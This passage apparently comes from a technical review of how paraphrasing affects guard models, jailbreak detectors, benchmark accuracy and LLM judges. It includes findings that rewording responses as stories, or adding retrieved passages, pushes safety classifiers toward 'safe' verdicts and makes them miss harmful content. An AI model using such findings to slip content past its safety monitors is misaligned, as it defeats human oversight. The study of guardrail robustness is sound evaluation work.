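| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
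| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

They conclude that the gains generalize. The flip rate for confidently unsafe responses falls in all six models, although Granite Guardian 8B's improvement could be the difference between one response in five and one in six. For ambiguous responses, the rate falls in five models. For confidently safe responses, it falls in ShieldGemma and the small Granite Guardian, which improve in all three ranges, but rises in both Llama Guards and the larger Granite Guardian. The benefit for those last three models is doubtful if most responses are confidently safe.

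Before training, Granite Guardian 2B was also far less robust to the new styles than to ordinary paraphrases. The new styles flipped its verdict on 49.4% of confidently safe responses, compared with 0.77% for ordinary paraphrases.

Some flips aren't mistakes, because the paraphrase changed the meaning. For example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows authorized visitors. Pinneri and Louizos tested their filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. The filter probably does better on real paraphrases, since only about a quarter of all the test pairs were close in meaning. A stricter setting raised the share of accepted pairs that were close in meaning to 92%, but it rejected more than nine in ten of the good pairs. One bad paraphrase is enough to count a response as flipped,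 so even a modest error rate inflates the number of flipped responses.

### Flips that correct and flips that degrade

A flip can also correct an error. If nearly all of the ToxiGen responses are harmless, many of the few that a guard model flags as unsafe are false alarms, and flipping one of them to safe makes the classification correct. This could explain much of the difference between 50% and 0.25% for Llama Guard 8B. Testing this would require safety labels for those responses.

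*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) did separate the two kinds of flip. It studied a different change to the input, in which a search system adds documents to the user's question. Three versions of Llama Guard and two GPT-oss models judged either 6,795 harmful questions or a language model's responses to them, with and without five Wikipedia passages added to each question. When the guards judged a response, its text stayed the same, so paraphrasing errors could not explain the flips.

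On average, the passages flipped 10.9% of judgements of questions. Of these flips, 72% were from right to wrong, and the rest were corrections. Llama Guard 4 changed its judgement on 24% of the harmful questions, and about 90% of those changes were from right to wrong. After subtracting the corrections, its error rate on those questions rose by about 19 percentage points.

The average flip rate for responses was 8.4%. The responses had no labels, so the researchers checked 150 flips by hand and found that 64% were degradations. This share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4, but they checked only 30 flips per model.

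On 1,569 harmless questions, the guards' judgements flipped about 14% of the time, but only 33% of those flips made the judgement worse. The passages seem to push judgements towards "safe", which corrects false alarms on harmless questions but makes the guards miss harmful ones. A test set with both kinds of question could therefore show many flips and almost no change in accuracy.

Reducing flips does not necessarily reduce harm. When the guards were instructed to ignore the passages, the flip rate for harmful questions fell in three of the five models, but the share of flips that were degradations rose in four. For example, a model that goes from 10 flips with 60% degradations to 8 flips with 80% makes slightly more new errors (6.4 instead of 6).

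### What would give worst-case accuracy

Pinneri and Louizos measured flips on unlabelled ToxiGen responses and accuracy on unparaphrased BeaverTails responses. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes the BeaverTails responses as coming from a different language model, Alpaca-7B. The two results can't be combined into a worst-case accuracy. To measure that, evaluators would have to paraphrase the labelled BeaverTails responses, have people confirm that each label still holds, and count the responses that the guard model labels correctly in every version. They should count safe and unsafe responses separately, so that a bias towards one label shows up as lower accuracy on the other.

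Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, came close to this. They rewrote 50 safe and 50 unsafe responses as bullet points, as news and as stories, and had people label the new versions, which matched the original labels almost perfectly. They report errors for each style:

| | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, unsafe missed | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
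| Llama Guard 3 8B, safe flagged | 12% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| ShieldGemma 9B, unsafe missed | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| ShieldGemma 9B, safe flagged | 10% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Stories make ShieldGemma more likely to answer "safe" whether or not the response is harmful. Eiras and colleagues did not report how many responses each model got right in all four versions, so worst-case accuracy can only be bounded. Applying the bounds from the first section separately to safe and unsafe responses puts it between 65% and 89% for Llama Guard and between 34% and 60% for ShieldGemma. Llama Guard therefore has higher worst-case accuracy on these responses.

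In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi measured errors on paraphrases of harmless prompts only. Five production classifiers wrongly rejected between 5% and 92% of these paraphrases. Setting a separate threshold for each prompt reduced false alarms to between 11% and 23%. It also reduced the share of jailbreak attempts detected from 36–100% to 10–42%, a drop that a test with only harmless prompts would not have shown.

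Some verdicts flip even when the wording stays the same. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested newer guards, which decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They reworded the user's request in six ways and, as a control, changed only its spacing. The spacing change flipped 12.7% of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, although the model ran at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness. She et al. also used temperature 0, so some of their GPT-oss flips may be noise of this kind.

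After subtracting the flips caused by spacing, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that rewording added at most 1.4 percentage points to any general-purpose model's flip rate, averaged over the six rewordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed at most one of its 3,660 verdicts under any rewording. It also gave the same verdict every time when the request was missing, so it was consistent because it did not use the text that changed.

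## Language models asked the same question in different words

A guard model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", but a language model answers questions in free text, and two correct answers may share few words. Evaluators therefore need a grader to mark each answer right or wrong. The earlier formulas then apply, with the wordings of a question as the transformation family.

Faghih and colleagues graded the maths benchmarks GSM8K (school problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems) with a program that compares final answers and treats 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. For SimpleQA (short factual questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), four language models labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a label counted only if at least three agreed. The results cover fewer questions than the samples, presumably because some answers got no agreed label. The TruthfulQA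 sample, for example, had 511 questions, but the results cover 405 for GPT-4.1 and 382 for Qwen-3 8B, so comparisons between models are slightly uneven.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone". A filter removed near copies before the two checks on meaning. On GSM8K, about eight paraphrases per question remained. The 13 tested models used deterministic decoding, which always picks the most likely next piece of text, so that random sampling would not change the answers.

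### The measures on one benchmark

The measures correspond to the terms used so far as follows:

| Name in the study | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Average paraphrase accuracy | Family average accuracy, with equal weights for a question's wordings |
| Reliable capability | Worst-case accuracy: right on every wording |
| Maximum capability | Best-case accuracy: right on at least one wording |
| Majority vote accuracy | Share of questions for which "correct" is the most common label |
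| Mismatch rate | Share of questions whose original label differs from the most common one |

On TruthfulQA, six of the models scored:

| Model | Original | Average | Majority vote | Worst case | Best case | Mismatch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 75.1% | 58.5% | 85.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 62.4% | 44.1% | 75.5% | 13.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 51.0% | 52.7% | 29.8% | 69.0% | 16.5% |
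| Qwen-3 8B | 47.4% | 49.9% | 50.8% | 31.9% | 68.3% | 15.7% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 28.8% | 13.1% | 51.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 7.0% | 37.4% | 23.1% |

The first three columns have similar values for every model. Across all four benchmarks, average accuracy usually differed from original accuracy by less than five points, and never by more than 7.3. In this table, worst-case accuracy is 10 to 23 points below original accuracy, and best-case accuracy is 9 to 22 points above it.

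The Qwen-3 models did better when they reasoned at length before answering. The 32B model's accuracy on the original TruthfulQA questions rose from 65.2% to 81.8%, and its worst-case accuracy rose from 44.1% to 69.8%, although fewer questions had usable results.

### How gains and losses cancel

Qwen-3 1.7B has the highest mismatch rate in the table, but its majority-vote accuracy equals its original accuracy. Based on counts recovered from the published percentages, the model got 65 of 385 questions right in the original wording. The majority vote lost 33.8% of those (22 questions) and gained 6.9% of the other 320 (also 22). The gains and losses cancel exactly, and the two rates differ because they have different denominators.

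These 44 questions make up about half of the 89 mismatches. On the other 45, the label moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy. A user might still care about the difference, since a wrong answer is more likely to mislead than a refusal to guess.

The same thing happens with GPT-4.1, a stronger model. On 1,040 SimpleQA questions, the majority vote lost 45 of the model's originally correct answers and gained 46 new ones, so accuracy rose by 0.1 percentage points.

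The cancellation is less complete on GSM8K, where average accuracy fell for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. One possible reason is that the models had seen the original problems in training. Faghih and colleagues argue that memorization can't be the whole explanation, because rewording also turns wrong answers into right ones. They are right, but memorization could still explain part of the drop, as could faulty paraphrases.

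### Mixed results and the gap between best and worst

With right-or-wrong grading, a model can be right on all wordings of a question, wrong on all of them, or right on some. Best-case accuracy counts the first and third groups, and worst-case accuracy counts only the first. Therefore

best-case accuracy − worst-case accuracy = share of questions with mixed results.

The appendix tables of Faghih and colleagues allow a check because they give the share of mixed results separately for questions that a model originally got right and questions it got wrong. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, these shares are 25.9% and 36.2%. The original accuracy is 94.0%, so the overall share is 0.94 × 25.9% + 0.06 × 36.2% = 26.5%.

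| Model on GSM8K | Best case | Worst case | Difference | Mixed share from the appendix | Mixed share in the main text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.5% | 70.0% | 26.5 | 26.5% | 15.05% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 96.7% | 67.9% | 28.8 | 28.8% | 16.49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.4% | 43.4% | 51.0 | 51.1% | 31.65% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 91.4% | 39.3% | 52.1 | 52.1% | 34.02% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 87.1% | 22.2% | 64.9 | 64.9% | 47.55% |

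The identity holds to within rounding, but the main text reports much lower shares. Its headline figure, that up to 47% of paraphrase sets contain conflicting answers, is probably too low, because the appendix implies about 65% for the same model and benchmark.

Another appendix table lists GPT-4.1's worst-case accuracy on GSM8K as 87.2% instead of 70.0%. The 87.2% can't be right if the other figures are. On average, 5.3% of a question's wordings received its less common label. At most half of the wordings in a mixed set can have that label, so at least 10.6% of the sets must be mixed. If the worst-case accuracy were 87.2%, only 9.3% of the sets could be mixed.

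The identity holds only roughly on MATH-500, where the two figures for GPT-4.1 are 11.9% and 9.8%. It doesn't apply to disagreement among three labels. On TruthfulQA, about 50% of Qwen-3 1.7B's sets contain more than one label, but the gap between best-case and worst-case accuracy is 30 points. The difference comes from the 20% of sets in which the model was never right but sometimes declined to answer.

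### More wordings, lower worst-case scores

Each added wording can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged. Best-case accuracy can only rise, by the same formula that gives the chance of finding a failure in k random draws. The table assumes that each answer is independent of the others:

| Wordings per question | Worst case, if 95% of answers are right | Best case, if 5% of answers are right |
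| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 36% | 64% |

The average stays at 95% or 5%. So a study with five paraphrases per question will tend to report better worst-case results than one with ten, even for the same model. The same problem arises within a study if the filters leave some questions with more paraphrases than others.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. The share of questions on which a model always chose the same option fell with each added paraphrase. Adding the paraphrases in reverse order gave almost the same results, so their number mattered more than their order.

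Evaluators can correct for the number of wordings if they publish how many the model got right for each question. If the model is right on r of n wordings, the chance that k randomly chosen ones are all right is

[r(r − 1)…(r − k + 1)] / [n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1)]

Averaging this over questions gives the expected worst-case accuracy for k wordings. A question that the model answers correctly in 8 of 10 wordings contributes 80% at k = 1, 22% at k = 5 and 0% at k = 10. Readers can then compare models from two studies at the same k.

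Using the same number of paraphrases does not make worst-case accuracies comparable if the paraphrases come from different sources. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had four language models each write eight paraphrases of the same factual questions and kept those that preserved the meaning. Qwen3-8B's worst-case accuracy was 5.7% on DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases and 10.8% on its own paraphrases, which stayed closer to the original wording.

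### Faulty paraphrases

Suppose that each question has ten paraphrases, and that each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of changing the meaning. Then about 40% of questions (1 − 0.95¹⁰) have at least one faulty paraphrase. A model that understands everything could have a worst-case accuracy of 60%, the same as a model that makes random errors on 5% of paraphrases that all preserve the meaning. The first model's average accuracy would still be 95%, and its majority vote would hardly change, because fewer than one question in 10,000 would have five or more faulty paraphrases.

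Faghih and colleagues found that people agreed with the automatic filter on 98.0% of pairs for TruthfulQA, 96.9% for SimpleQA, 94.6% for MATH-500 and 92.4% for GSM8K. If every disagreement on GSM8K were a faulty paraphrase, and the faults were independent, about 49% of its questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Yet GPT-4.1 got 70% of the questions right in every wording, so many of the disputed paraphrases must leave the answer unchanged or be concentrated on a few questions.

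Faghih and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which kept a paraphrase only if GPT-5 also accepted it. This raised the agreement with people on GSM8K to about 97.7%. They conclude that the instability remains. This is clearly true of the weaker models: GPT-3.5's mismatch rate went from 12.7% to 12.8%, and Qwen-3 0.6B's from 17.7% to 18.8%. But GPT-4.1's rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. For the best models, faulty paraphrases may therefore have caused a third to a half of the measured mismatches, and they will account for a growing share of apparent errors as models improve.

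Studies that check their paraphrases less thoroughly are harder to interpret. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) found that two small models lost 6 to 10 points on reworded science questions. The automatic checks covered properties such as length and formatting, and some paraphrases inspected by hand had added or dropped information.

### Does one right answer reveal hidden knowledge?

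Faghih and colleagues interpret best-case accuracy as a measure of latent knowledge, which a model has but can't always retrieve. They argue that a free-text answer is very unlikely to be right by chance. A model that knew only that the capital of France is a city would have thousands of names to choose from. They also distinguish their test from repeated sampling, because each wording gets a single deterministic answer.

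Changing the wording still gives the model several tries, however, and a model rarely guesses among thousands of equally likely names. If it has narrowed the answer to five candidates and picks one at random for each wording, at least one of nine wordings will get the right answer 87% of the time, even though the model knows only that the answer is one of the five. A best-case success can also come from a single grading error in the model's favour or from a paraphrase that happens to make the question easier.

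How much luck matters depends on the benchmark. Qwen-3 14B attempted about 75% of the SimpleQA questions and got 5.0% right in the original wording, but its best-case accuracy was only 7.8%. Lucky guesses are evidently rare on SimpleQA, which supports Faghih and colleagues' argument. On TruthfulQA, where many questions have few plausible answers, Qwen-3 1.7B's best-case accuracy is more than twice its original accuracy (37.4% against 16.9%). "Correct" was its most common label on only 16.9% of the questions, which is less than half of those it got right at least once.

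Faghih and colleagues had seven models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, and six gave more correct answers. But most of the six also attempted many more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its incorrect ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so the share of its attempts that were right fell from 19% to 15%. For GPT-4.1, this share rose slightly, from 44% to 45%. The gains for several models may therefore reflect more guessing rather than better retrieval of what they know.

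A training experiment by Yu and colleagues is also evidence against treating best-case accuracy as a measure of knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on difficult paraphrases of factual questions. On one test, its average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 26.4% and its worst-case accuracy from 6.1% to 16.9%, but its best-case accuracy fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. If best-case accuracy measured knowledge, the model would have lost knowledge while becoming more accurate. A simpler explanation is that its answers varied less, so it had fewer chances to be right by luck, although training can also cause some forgetting.

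Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, propose a fairer way to look for hidden knowledge in multiple-choice tests, where the evaluator scores each option by how probable the model finds its text. They reword the options rather than the question, and give each option the score of its most probable wording:

score of option i = maxⱼ log P(wording j of option i | question)

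The model is right if the correct option has the highest score. Since the wrong options also get their best wording, extra tries do not automatically favour the right answer. Rewording only the correct option raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points. Janeiro and colleagues tested the method on English and Spanish models trained on the same texts in the two languages, so the models should know the same things. The gap between them was more than two points with ordinary scoring and less than one with the new method.

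### Results for newer models

The models that Faghih and colleagues evaluated, such as GPT-4.1 and the Qwen-3 family, are old by December 2026. Yu and colleagues included GPT-5. They trained a small language model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause errors, so their test is a search for failures rather than a sample of ordinary rewording. The error columns cover only questions that each model first got right, and the last column converts the results to a share of all questions:

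| Model, SimpleQuestions benchmark | Original accuracy | Wrong on one paraphrase | Wrong on at least one of five | Right on the original and all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 9.8% | 25.3% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.0% | 24.1% | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.1% | 23.3% | 56.9% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.3% | 30.4% | 71.4% | 6.1% |

Paraphrases do not count as failures if a judge model rejected them for changing the meaning. GPT-5 is much more stable than the others, but it still fails on a quarter of the questions it seemed to know. If its errors were independent, it would have failed on about 40%, so its errors cluster on certain questions.

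The search was partly tailored to Qwen2.5-3B, whose errors served as the training signal. A larger paraphrasing model raised Qwen2.5-3B's five-paraphrase error rate from 71.4% to 86.7%, but raised GPT-5's only from 25.3% to 26.0%. A paraphrasing model trained against GPT-5 might find more of GPT-5's failures.

Ordinary paraphrases do much less damage. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of rewording on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful kind on each benchmark lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. These are drops in total accuracy, where answers that became correct offset answers that became wrong, so many more answers could have changed than the drops suggest.

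Romanou and colleagues therefore also split the variation in a model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to the wording. If pᵢ is the share of wordings of question i that the model gets right, and A is its average accuracy, then

share due to wording = [(1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / [A(1 − A)]

A model that gets the same 80% of questions right in every wording has a share of 0, and one that gets every question right in 80% of its wordings has a share of 1, although both average 80%. When the wordings included typos, padding and added context as well as paraphrases, the share was about half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Each model ran only once per wording, so these shares include any random variation between runs.

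### Whether rewording changes model rankings

Lunardi and colleagues found that paraphrasing benchmark questions lowers models' scores but mostly preserves their rankings. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, 28 of the 34 models did worse on paraphrases than on the original questions, and one did better. Kendall's tau between the models' accuracy rankings on the original and paraphrased questions was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so fewer than about 5% of model pairs changed order.

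This stability partly reflects the choice of models, whose average accuracies ranged from 24% to 87%. A loss of a few points could easily reorder the top three, which were only a point apart, but not two models 30 points apart. The rankings also use ordinary accuracy rather than worst-case accuracy. In the TruthfulQA results, GPT-3.5 beats Qwen-3 8B on original, average, majority-vote and best-case accuracy but trails it on worst-case accuracy (29.8% against 31.9%). With about 400 questions per model, that two-point gap could be due to chance.

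Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This conflicts less with the previous result than it seems to, because they count any change in order, and tau is still 0.87 if two neighbours among six models swap places. Their changes also include typos and stray quotation marks, which reordered the models more than milder edits did.

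Consistency alone is a poor basis for ranking models. Lunardi and colleagues found that the correlation between consistency and accuracy was −0.51 among smaller models and +0.79 among larger ones. Four of the weakest models had identical scores on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. They probably chose the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent but no more accurate than guessing.

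### Judges given reworded instructions

Language models also grade other models' answers, and the wording of the grading instructions can affect the result. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models the original instructions and four paraphrases for each of several grading tasks. People who compared the instructions mostly thought they described the same task, with an average rating of 76 out of 100.

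They measured agreement between the five sets of grades with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two labels are equally common and the grades agree 70% of the time, κ is 0.4. Repeating the same instructions gave a κ of 0.89, and people who worked from the reworded instructions reached 0.80. For the judge models, rewording reduced the average κ to 0.40 in one of the paper's summaries and 0.24 in another. Even with the same instructions and almost no sampling randomness, about 10% of the judgements differed between runs, so some of the flips in other paraphrase studies may also be noise.

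The study then had a judge rank four models under each wording. Agreement on the individual grades turned out to be a poor guide to whether the ranking would hold:

| Grading task | Average κ across judge models | Changed rank positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness of answers | 0.47 | 43.3% (SQuAD v2) |
| Overall quality of open-ended responses | 0.28 | 0% (DailyDialog), 10% (Persona) |

On SQuAD v2, GPT-4o ranked from first to third, depending on the wording. Kappa treats a 7 and an 8 as disagreement, so a judge that gives every model one more point under a new wording has a low kappa but produces the same ranking. Conversely, a few changed grades can reorder nearly tied models. Near ties are likely because the ranking tests used only 100 examples per task.

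Subasic and colleagues recommend using several wordings and keeping a grade only if more than half of them produce it. On one dataset, this raised the correlation with human grades to 0.63, compared with 0.54 for the average over all five wordings. But on tasks with more than two possible grades, about 41% of cases had no majority, and these excluded cases are probably the harder ones. Using the average for those cases preserved the advantage on one of three datasets and eliminated it on the other two.

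They also suggest that the problem persists in newer models, based on a comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. But their figures measure how closely the two models agree, with κ between 0.25 and 0.82 depending on the task. Testing GPT-5.1's own stability would require comparing its grades under different wordings.
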